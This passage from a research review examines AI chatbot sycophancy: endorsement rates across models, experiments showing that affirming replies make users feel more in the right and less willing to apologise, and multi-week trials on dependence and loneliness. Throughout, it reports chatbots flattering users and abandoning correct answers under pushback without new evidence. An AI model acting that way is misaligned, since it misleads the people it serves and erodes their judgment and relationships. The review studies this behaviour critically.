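These rates are far below 87%, mainly because Anthropic's percentages are shares of all guidance conversations, including those in which Claude took no side. In the data from Cheng and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 has an endorsement rate of 79% on advice questions, but it openly endorsed the user's action in only 18% of all its replies. The 18% figure is the fairer comparison, and it falls between Anthropic's overall rate and its rate for relationships.

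The two teams also measured different things. The first measure includes endorsements that the user deserved, while Anthropic's classifier counted only excessive agreement or praise. The questions differed too, as more than half of Anthropic's guidance conversations were about health or careers, where facts often limit what a chatbot can sensibly endorse. The Claude models were about a year newer.

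Anthropic's figure also has weaknesses. The company was evaluating its own product and used another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, to grade it. If the two models share a blind spot, the true rate is higher. Staff checked only a small subset of the grades by hand.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those in which the user did not, a difference that a test limited to one reply would miss. Users pushed back most often in conversations about relationships, doing so in 21% of them.

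### A friendlier style, 2023 to 2025

None of these studies tracks affirmation over several years. The best long-term data are on a related habit, relationship-seeking. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking, which the team defined to include humour. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

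To make the scale more concrete, the team built versions of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, with adjustable amounts of the behaviour, using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity while it wrote. At a strength of 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is at its most relationship-seeking, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The median model released in 2025 matched a strength of 0.28, just over a quarter of the way from Llama's usual manner to its most relationship-seeking.

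This trend is good evidence that chatbots became more sociable, but much weaker evidence that they became more sycophantic, since a chatbot can joke and sympathise with a user and still tell them to apologise. The series also ends in 2025, and a single model did the scoring.

### The models of late 2026

The most useful comparison of recent models comes from Pulipaka and colleagues, who tested eight in September 2026 on conversations with five user messages and five replies. Another model played the user and adapted its pressure to the chatbot's replies. In one of their illustrations, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The chatbot answers that a missed deadline doesn't establish intent. The user offers no new evidence but writes, "I need you to take my side." The chatbot fails if it now calls the delay deliberate, but it can express any amount of sympathy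 without failing.

A judge model scored each conversation from 1 (a pass) to 4, and the team counted 2 or more as a failure. Over 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, the failure rates of the models included:

- Grok 4.6: 26.2%
- GPT-6 Astra: 27.4%
- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 42.3%
- GLM 5.3: 55.1%
- Gemini 3.8 Flash: 64.4%

The eight models also included Claude Fable 5.1, and five of the eight failed in roughly half the scenarios or more. Failures were most frequent in scenarios about family and friends and least frequent in those about science and technology. The most common failure was giving way when the user pushed back without a new reason, which happened in a third of scenarios on average. No model failed the opposite test, in which the user gave good evidence and the chatbot should have changed its answer.

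Grok's low rate may partly reflect coldness rather than resistance to flattering users. On 110 further scenarios, the team separately scored whether each chatbot acknowledged what the user had shared. Grok failed 26.4% of these, while the other seven models each failed 5.5% or less.

These percentages don't estimate how often the models flatter people in ordinary use. The team wrote two versions of each scenario, and if only one made DeepSeek's model fail, they kept that one. A single clause of undeserved praise could count as a failure, and only about a third of the failures were more serious than that. 94% of the failures came after the chatbot's first reply. This fits Anthropic's finding about pushback, but it also reflects the scenarios, which apply pressure as the conversation goes on.

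Claude has become less sycophantic, at least by Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7, trained partly on difficult relationship conversations, showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, though excessively discouraging or moralising replies had become slightly more common.

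The evidence doesn't show that chatbots as a whole have become less affirming. The scores from 2025 and 2026 come from different prompts, counting rules and judges, and changing the judge alone can change a score substantially. Pulipaka and colleagues showed this by repeating an older test of whether a model changes its answers to mathematical and medical questions when challenged. Of 400 items, 23% counted as sycophantic when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 10% did when Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same answers.

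A fairer comparison keeps the prompts and the judge fixed, as Cheng and colleagues did for GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5. On the problematic actions, which a safety tester might worry about, open endorsement fell from 15% of all replies to 4%. On ordinary advice questions it rose from 19% to 39% because GPT-5 took sides more often. The official endorsement rate on those questions, which leaves out replies that take no side, stayed at 91%. The comparison covers only two models from one company.

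## What a single affirming conversation does to people

After testing the 11 models, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on 2,405 American adults. People who got an affirming reply about a quarrel felt more in the right, and were less willing to make amends, than people who got a disapproving one. The gap was wide when the quarrel was imaginary and narrower when it was the participant's own. None of the experiments included a neutral reply, so it is hard to say what produced the gap.

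### Imagined quarrels and real ones

For the imagined quarrels, the team picked four posts from r/AmITheAsshole where the top comment blamed the poster but GPT-4o did not. Each participant read one post, imagined having written it, and read one reply. The affirming replies were GPT-4o's own. To make the disapproving replies, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the affirming ones in the same style but with Reddit's verdict and arguments. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how right their behaviour had been and how much they agreed with three statements about repairing the relationship, such as "I should apologize for what happened".

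The team ran two experiments with this design. One also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether participants believed an AI or a person had written it.

For the third experiment, Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881 who could not recall a real conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or meddling in someone else's business. The 800 people who remained after attention checks each discussed their conflict with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The affirming version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do without such instructions.

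| Experiment | Participants | Affirmed group felt more in the right by | Affirmed group was less willing to repair by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | 2.04 points (62%) | 1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, supposed author varied | 801 | 1.53 points (43%) | 1.03 points (21%) |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points (25%) | 0.49 points (10%) |

The difference in points is a better guide than the percentage, which depends on where the scale starts. If the team had numbered the same answers from 0 to 6, the 25% difference in the live chat would have been about 33%. The average rating for feeling in the right was about 4.2 points in the disapproved group and 5.2 in the affirmed group.

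In the live chat, affirmation had a sizeable effect on feeling in the right (*d* of about 0.6) and a small effect on willingness to make amends (about 0.26), based on rough estimates from the published confidence intervals. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 60% of the affirmed group were less willing to make amends than the average person in the disapproved group.

The live chat probably had smaller effects because people knew more about their own quarrels. Someone imagining a quarrel has only a few paragraphs and a reply to go on. The woman who insulted her sister over the birthday dinner remembers the look on her sister's face, and had probably formed a view of the evening before she opened the chatbot.

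In the messages from the imagined quarrels, 75% of the people who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the analysis of the ratings, which the team had committed to in advance.

In another exploratory analysis of the live chat, the affirming model mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving one did, and it prompted users to consider that person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages. This may explain the chat's effect, since users who don't consider the other side may see less reason to apologise.

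Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of the affirming replies roughly 9 to 15% higher. In the live chat, they trusted the affirming model 8 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Developers train on ratings like these. But people may dislike hearing from a machine that they behaved immorally, so the comparison doesn't show that they prefer flattery to impartiality.

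### Tone and verdict

The tone experiment bears on whether "style" is the right name for the problem. The team had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the voice of a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you", while keeping the content the same. Each participant read either a warm or a machine-like reply, which either affirmed or disapproved.

Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and it didn't significantly change the effect of affirmation. An experiment of this size could have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point, but it is very unlikely to have missed one close to the two-point difference between affirmation and disapproval.

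In the sisters' quarrel, a chatbot might write, "Oh, I'm so sorry, you were brave to stand up for yourself," or "On this account, the response was proportionate to the provocation." The second sounds like an assessment, but on this evidence both would leave the woman about equally sure of herself.

Tone did affect moral trust, the belief that the adviser is honest and means well. The published coefficients imply that moral trust was about 0.6 points higher for affirming replies than for disapproving ones when the replies were machine-like, but almost no higher when they were warm. A friendly manner may therefore make criticism easier to accept, although this was a single, barely significant result.

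Knowing that the adviser was an AI did not detectably protect people either. In the experiment on authorship, participants rated the replies higher and trusted them more when they believed a person had written them. But their judgments of the quarrel shifted by a similar amount whether they believed the writer was a person or an AI.

Affirmation had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. Cheng and colleagues measured this perception rather than assigning it, so people may instead have called a reply objective because it had persuaded them. In the live chat, participants described the affirming model with words such as "fair" and "free from bias", and the researchers found no detectable difference in how often the two groups mentioned objectivity. This suggests that many users don't notice when a chatbot is taking their side.

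In a single exchange, a chatbot's verdict and the reasons it gives distort users' judgment. These experiments give little reason to think that its warmth, informality or sympathy does too. A developer who made a chatbot colder without changing its verdicts would probably not help users judge their quarrels better, and users who watch for gushing language will miss affirmation given in a measured tone. The problem is one of style only if "style" includes a habit of siding with whoever is asking.

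Tone still matters because it can affect what a model says. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to sound warm also made them endorse more false beliefs. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone but held the content fixed, so their experiment could not detect harm caused by warmer models saying different things.

Warmth may also affect people more strongly when they are in other states of mind, or over longer periods. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI use, proposes that feeling understood and validated can capture a person's beliefs, whatever the chatbot is validating. This hypothesis concerns a much more extreme situation, so one written reply to an imagined quarrel is a poor test of it.

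### Affirmation or missing criticism

The main weakness of the three experiments is that none included a neutral reply, so the results can't show how much of the gap came from affirmation and how much from disapproval. If an impartial chatbot would have left people in the live chat at 5.0 for feeling in the right, affirmation raised them by only 0.2 points and disapproval lowered them by 0.8. If the impartial figure were 4.4, affirmation would account for most of the gap. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline.

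In the imagined quarrels, Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so it is reasonable to count fewer apologies as a worse outcome. That is harder to justify for the live chat, because nobody had judged the real quarrels. The disapproving model had instructions to treat every user's actions as unacceptable, even when the user had done nothing wrong, so some of its users may have ended up too ready to apologise.

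Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a related question in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepted that the experiments establish a causal link but questioned the human baselines in the survey of models, because highly rated online comments may not resemble real social life, where people "are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). The objection also applies to the experiments, since a disapproving reply is the wrong comparison for anyone who would otherwise have asked a loyal friend.

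In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues answered that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and an outside opinion. They defended using the judgments of strangers with no stake in the conflict, since many people expect an AI to be a neutral outsider. They called it "an open question" whether close friends would side with the user more or less often than strangers do.

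A later experiment did include a neutral comparison, though it measured different outcomes. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had found in a three-week trial that people with an affirming chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives than people with a neutral one. To test whether the chatbot had turned them against the people they quarrelled with, the team ran a preregistered experiment, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. It compared affirming with neutral AI in conflict scenarios among 1,099 people. After one conversation, participants who had used the affirming AI did not blame the other person more or show less perspective-taking.

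This null result deserves some weight. If the team split participants evenly between the two conditions, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as *d* = 0.17. Cheng and Lee, who are listed first on the *Science* paper, also co-wrote this one, so it doesn't come from a rival group that wanted to overturn the earlier finding.

The null experiment counts against the mechanism that Cheng and colleagues suggested, in which affirming replies draw attention away from the other person. If active affirmation worked that way, perspective-taking should have fallen. But the experiment doesn't contradict the *Science* paper outright, because it tested only blame and perspective-taking. The woman could blame her sister no more than before and still feel less need to apologise.

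Perhaps active affirmation adds little, and most of the gap in the earlier experiments came from disapproving replies that made people reconsider. Or perhaps participants took the neutral AI's replies as approval, so both groups felt endorsed. Either way, replacing a chatbot's praise with neutrality might not make people more willing to apologise, and the chatbot might have to tell them what they did wrong.

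Affirmation does have small effects of its own after a single conversation, though on people's wish to talk to someone else rather than on their verdict about a quarrel. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with an affirming or a neutral AI and then imagine raising it with a friend, partner or relative. The affirmed group expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (*d* = 0.26).

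To test whether people prefer affirmation to impartiality, the team also let 500 people try affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels. 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Political opinions and self-regard

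Experiments on political opinion come closer to separating the effects of affirmation from those of challenge, because they included a control group that discussed an unrelated topic. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a version that validated their view, one with a version that questioned it, and one with the model without special instructions. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

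Everyone rated their opinion and their certainty before and after the conversation. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Affirmation therefore accounted for a little over half of the gap in extremity between the two chatbots. People's judgments of their own quarrels may not respond the way their opinions on gun control do, but this split suggests that comparing an affirming chatbot with a disapproving one, rather than with a control, could roughly double the apparent effect of affirmation.

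The model without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The experiment therefore shows that a deliberately agreeable chatbot can make political attitudes more extreme, but gives no clear sign that GPT-4o did so by default.

In the second experiment, people discussed abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with GPT-5. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to test which part of an agreeable reply changes opinions. Some chatbots supported or opposed the user's view with facts, while others only validated or challenged it. Among the chatbots that used facts, the agreeable ones left people more extreme than the disagreeable ones did. Iyer reports no such difference among those that didn't use facts. The one-sided choice of facts explained how far people's opinions moved, while validation explained how much they enjoyed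 the conversation.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a reason why one-sided evidence persuades even a sensible person. Someone who sees only confirming evidence, and doesn't know that the chatbot selected it, will reasonably become more certain without getting any closer to the truth.

This fits the result on tone, since in both cases a pleasant manner changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than their opinion of the issue. It is also a reason to look more closely at the imagined quarrels, where the affirming replies contained arguments as well as a verdict. Nobody has tested what effect a bare "you were right" would have had.

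Rathje and colleagues also found that talking to an agreeable chatbot made participants more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so users who suspect a slanted answer are likely to distrust the wrong chatbot.

### From intentions to conduct

*In defense of social friction* (Perry, 2026), a commentary published alongside the *Science* paper, summarised the finding as "Sycophantic AI distorts social judgments and behaviors." The evidence is direct for judgments but thin for behaviour.

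The repair scale measured whether participants thought they should make amends, which is weaker than intending to. Its statements all begin with "I should", and people often agree that they should apologise and then don't. The messages are closer to actual behaviour, but participants wrote them in the role of someone else, to a person they would never meet. They also risked nothing by writing them, whereas a real sister might refuse an apology.

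Attitudes predict conduct to some degree. *Intuition, reflection, and prosociality* measured people's prosocial attitudes in a laboratory and later observed the same people in a field experiment. Those with stronger prosocial attitudes behaved more prosocially. But the study compared people whose attitudes already differed, so it doesn't show that a chatbot can change someone's conduct by shifting their answers half a point. A shift that small could also fade by the evening.

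In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with an affirming chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people with a neutral one, but both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. There is no such follow-up for the quarrels themselves. When the live chats ended, Cheng and colleagues told participants that the experiment had assigned the AI's stance, which was not a real judgment of them. They owed participants that explanation, but giving it would have made it hard to learn afterwards whether the affirming conversations had stopped anyone from apologising.

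## What weeks of use do to people

An experiment that ends with the conversation can't show whether its effect soon fades, persists with continued use, or grows. Three randomised trials have followed people for three or four weeks. One varied whether ChatGPT spoke or wrote, another how strongly a chatbot invited friendship, and the third how much a chatbot affirmed its users. The differences between groups were mostly small, and few clearly widened over time.

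### Heavy users and loneliness

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 981 adults who used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each pairing one of three versions of the chatbot with one of three kinds of conversation. One version replied in text, another spoke in a professional manner, and the third spoke in a more expressive and emotionally engaging way. Participants discussed either anything they liked, a set personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), or a set impersonal topic (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

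Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the month and had less contact with other people, even after the team adjusted for each person's starting levels. They also scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The link with dependence was about three times as steep as the link with loneliness.

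Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper on the same trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) sorted participants into tenths by total usage time. In the highest tenths, social contact clearly fell and dependence clearly rose.

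The researchers assigned the type of chatbot, but participants decided how long to talk to it, so these links don't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start accounts for people who were already lonely, but not for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably finish the trial lonelier, and might well have talked to the chatbot more because of the breakup.

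Across the whole sample, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Phang and colleagues report that the team recruited 2,539 people, so only 39% completed the study, and those who stayed may have got on better with the chatbot than those who left.

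The comparisons between types of chatbot seem more trustworthy because people were randomly assigned to each type. For a given amount of use, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and the engaging voice was associated with the largest reduction in dependence. One might expect the opposite if a more human manner draws people in.

But comparing people "for a given amount of use" could make text look worse even if it did no harm, because keen users generally scored higher on dependence. People with the engaging voice chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and people with text for 4.4, so someone who chatted for six minutes was typical of the voice group but unusually keen for the text group.

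The trial also provides little evidence about the effects of validation. The text chatbot validated users' feelings in 15% of its messages, compared with 11% for the engaging voice and 9% for the neutral one. But the neutral voice did not produce the least dependence, as it should have if validation drove dependence.

Phang and colleagues also ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations from ordinary ChatGPT use, searching for emotional cues such as users seeking support or the chatbot calling someone by a pet name. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most people set off most of the classifiers rarely or never. Emotional conversations were concentrated in about a tenth of these users, and made up more than half of a few users' conversations.

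The team followed these heavy users for up to three months. Most showed little change in emotional cues, and the overall trend was flat or slightly downward, though one small group showed more cues over time and another showed fewer. This counts against the idea that months of use generally draw people into a more emotional relationship with ChatGPT. However, the team began tracking people on the day they ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users, so their attachment could have grown before then.

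Surveys have the same problem with cause and effect. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to more anxiety and depression, including one of US adults by Perlis and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* (2026). They note that it is unclear whether the conversations make people more anxious and depressed or whether anxious and depressed people have more of these conversations.

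### Setting a dose of friendliness

Researchers have to control a chatbot's manner to find out how it affects people over time. Kirk and colleagues, who had found that chatbots became more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025, controlled it with their steering vector.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers before it produces each word. The team collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking version and one relationship-avoiding version. They then searched for a single list of numbers, v, that made the model likelier to write the first kind of reply when they added it at one layer, and likelier to write the second kind when they subtracted it. In the trial, the model's internal activity at that layer became

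usual activity + λ × v

where λ is the dose. Each participant talked to one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, with λ set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

Written instructions can also make a chatbot friendly, but users can undo them. In one test, simulated users asked the chatbot halfway through to change its manner, for instance to talk as if they were close friends. Ratings of the steered model changed by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while ratings of models that relied on instructions changed by about four points.

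The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. On a standard test of it, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. The trial therefore tested warmth, simulated emotion and agreement together, and its results don't show which of them caused which effect.

In spring 2025 the team enrolled 2,028 British adults to talk to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomly assigned each person to discuss emotional and personal matters or British political issues, with a chatbot that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the end. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered further questions a month later.

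### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction separate "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually occur together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues tested whether this happens with friendly chatbots.

After each conversation, people rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because engagement ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two at any stage.

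This result matters for how developers train chatbots, because people who rate single replies judge a chatbot's manner at about the point when friendliness is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings systematically overestimate how much people will like a friendly style in the long run.

The main measure of wanting was separation distress, which participants reported each week by rating their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". People with relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher on average. Distress rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and rose faster at higher doses. People with friendly versions also scored about 6 points higher on interest in future AI companionship, whereas a single session had no clear effect on that interest a month later.

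Most of the rise in distress came in the fourth and final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. In the first week, the same question was only about a break until Monday. The increase may therefore reflect the end of the trial more than attachment growing week by week, although an impending loss might also expose an attachment that people hadn't noticed.

To avoid relying on questionnaires alone, the team told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and leaving at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Still, 44% said goodbye, and they reported far more separation distress than those who left. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned them to the longer or shorter trial. Within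 the month-long trial, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking versions, as a group, than to relationship-avoiding ones.

Liking and wanting both peaked at a moderate dose of friendliness, about 0.5, and fell at the highest dose, where the chatbot's displays of emotion and claims to lived experience may have put people off. The median model released in 2025, at 0.28, was closer to this peak than to the cold end of the scale. Making such a model somewhat friendlier would probably increase both its appeal and its users' attachment to it.

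### The people who want it more and like it less

Averages can hide people whose liking and wanting move in opposite directions. Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each participant's liking for the chatbot and wanting of it, measured as separation distress, rose or fell over time. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the team calls a profile of dependency.

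The sorting used only whether each measure rose or fell, so someone whose enjoyment fell a little and whose sadness rose a little counts the same as someone in real distress. Separation distress also rose for the average participant, mainly because the trial was ending, which pushes people towards this profile whatever the chatbot is like. For both reasons, it would be wrong to read the 23% as the share of users who became dependent.

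The comparison between versions is more informative. One additional person fitted the profile for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one (the "number needed to harm"). With the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%, so most of the people who fitted the profile after using a relationship-seeking version would probably have fitted it after using a relationship-avoiding one too. The p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test for an increase, and the more usual two-sided test would give about 0.05.

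The topic of conversation mattered about as much as the chatbot's manner. The number needed to harm was also 23 for discussing emotional matters instead of politics. It was 11 for a friendly chatbot and emotional topics together, compared with a cold chatbot and politics. This combination most resembles using a chatbot as a confidant, and the evidence for it is statistically stronger (p = 0.002). "Harm" here still means a pattern of answers on two rating scales.

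The chatbot's manner had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The team combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (mostly depression, anxiety and general well-being) and another for social health (loneliness and social connection). After four weeks, the difference in emotional health between people using relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04, slightly in favour of the relationship-seeking versions but compatible with no effect.

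An interval that narrow rules out an average effect on emotional health even a quarter the size of what researchers usually call small, at least for a month of short conversations among the general public. A few people could still have been harmed without it showing in the averages.

Topic did have a tiny effect on health. People who talked about their emotional lives for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who talked about politics. Judging from a comparison with the single-session trial, the political group had improved while the emotional group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may have failed to help more than they harmed, but caution that people were not randomly assigned to the two trials.

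### Three weeks of affirmation

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to testing ordinary agreement on its own. It involved 1,364 American adults. Three groups used an affirming, neutral or challenging AI, and a fourth used no AI. All three AIs ran on GPT-4o with identical instructions about tone, and differed only in how they responded to users' views.

People in the three AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks. They picked from 16 topics, each about something unwise they were considering or had already done, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The team chose these topics because uncritical support could do harm in such cases. The effects would presumably be smaller for someone who mostly asks a chatbot about recipes and spreadsheets.

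The affirming and neutral groups differed on one of the four primary outcomes the team had named in advance. People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to an AI, and this preference was weaker in the affirming group by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.19).

The affirming AI had no clear effect on the other three outcomes. People who used it felt about as well understood by other people as the neutral group did (*d* = −0.08). Their intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that they might be wrong, was almost identical (*d* = 0.01). They also did not rate themselves further above the average person than the neutral group did (*d* = 0.06), although Rathje and colleagues had found an increase after a single conversation about politics.

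Satisfaction with real social contact, the result the paper's title refers to, averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the affirming group and 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20). The groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (*d* = −0.03), so any change was in how people felt about that contact.

Social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, which the researchers had said beforehand they would measure but had not made one of the main tests. A trial that measures many secondary outcomes will usually find a difference in one or two of them by chance. The researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons within each hypothesis (p = 0.022 after correction), but not across all outcomes. The finding is plausible and worth trying to replicate, but it is weaker evidence than the change in where people would turn for advice.

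The trial supports the claim that an affirming chatbot is worse than a neutral one in this respect, but leaves open whether it is worse than no chatbot. The same gap would appear if the neutral AI improved people's social lives a little and the affirming one did nothing. Comparing both with the group that had no AI should show whether affirmation harms people or neutrality helps them, but the paper's main text gives no results for that group. The group also answered only the first and last surveys, which limits what it could add on satisfaction, because the team tracked satisfaction during the three weeks.

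The effects were not stronger in people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. This is some evidence that the effects don't depend on an especially vulnerable minority, though trials need many more people to detect differences between subgroups than to detect an average effect.

### Understanding that takes no effort

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that a pleasant chatbot makes people enjoy human company less by changing the standard by which they judge it. Another possible explanation is that the chatbot turns users against the people they quarrel with, but the team's one-conversation experiment on blame found no sign of this.

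Their smaller experiments suggest how this happens. When 228 people rated the support they would want with a personal problem, they valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths more from someone close to them than from an AI (*d* = 0.77 and 0.64). They valued practical information about equally from both. In another experiment, 391 people discussed a problem with either an affirming or a neutral AI. The affirming AI scored higher on emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and recognition (*d* = 0.73), but not on information. It therefore provided more of the kinds of support that people in the first experiment preferred to get from someone close to them.

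Suppose the woman who insulted her sister over the birthday dinner tells a friend about it. The friend asks what exactly she said, gets distracted by a phone call and then brings up a quarrel of her own. This is a good conversation by most standards, but it might feel like hard work after two weeks of evenings with a chatbot that grasped her point at once and never changed the subject.

In the three-week trial, participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. In the affirming group, the difference was only 0.13 points. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. Feeling understood by the AI did not account for the drop by itself.

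Such an analysis can't prove the mechanism, because the researchers assigned the chatbot but didn't control the gap. A participant who fell out with her friends during the trial would feel less understood by them and less satisfied with her social life, whatever the AI had written. Still, the explanation fits the other results. People in the affirming group felt no less understood by others than before and saw them just as often, but enjoyed their company slightly less, as we would expect if their standards had risen.

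It also fits the reasons people gave for choosing the affirming AI when they tried all three styles. They found it the most understanding, and they were more likely than people who chose the challenging AI to say it was the easiest to talk to.

A trial at Google DeepMind offers partial support. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version could draw on earlier conversations, one had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and one had no information about the user. Participants who used the version with memory or the one with no information became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, but those who used the version with a profile did not.

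This study also had no group without AI, so the fall could have other causes. The difference between versions is harder to dismiss because the researchers assigned participants to them at random, although that difference was clearly significant only for experts and marginal for friends. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on a stored profile seems more like a machine, so it is a less tempting substitute for a person. But that doesn't explain why the version with no information about the user had the same result as the one with a memory.

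### Whether people act on the advice

A chatbot's verdict matters more if people act on it. The quarrel experiments measured only what people intended to do, but Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people weeks later what they had done, in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. The team, mostly from Britain's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

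Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, whose advice was presumably about their hobbies. More than 60% followed even advice that an automatic grader rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was.

Receiving the advice lowered well-being temporarily, but by the follow-up there was no difference from the hobby group. The advice was mostly sound, and the team's filter had blocked the 0.09% of messages that might have been harmful. The trial also didn't vary how much the AI agreed with people. It shows that a single conversation can influence what people report doing weeks later, so bad advice about a quarrel would probably have consequences. The trial gives no evidence of how often chatbots give such advice or what happens to the relationships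 afterwards.

### Steady differences and growing ones

People often describe the risk of an agreeable chatbot as something that builds up. A trial can test this directly by measuring two groups repeatedly. In the simplest case,

gap between the groups after t weeks = steady difference + growth × t

If the effect does not grow, an affirmed person is a little less satisfied in every week of use, but no worse off in the tenth week than in the first. If it does grow, the harm accumulates. A steady effect is still harmful while it lasts, but it gives much less reason to expect a small effect after three weeks to become a large one after three years.

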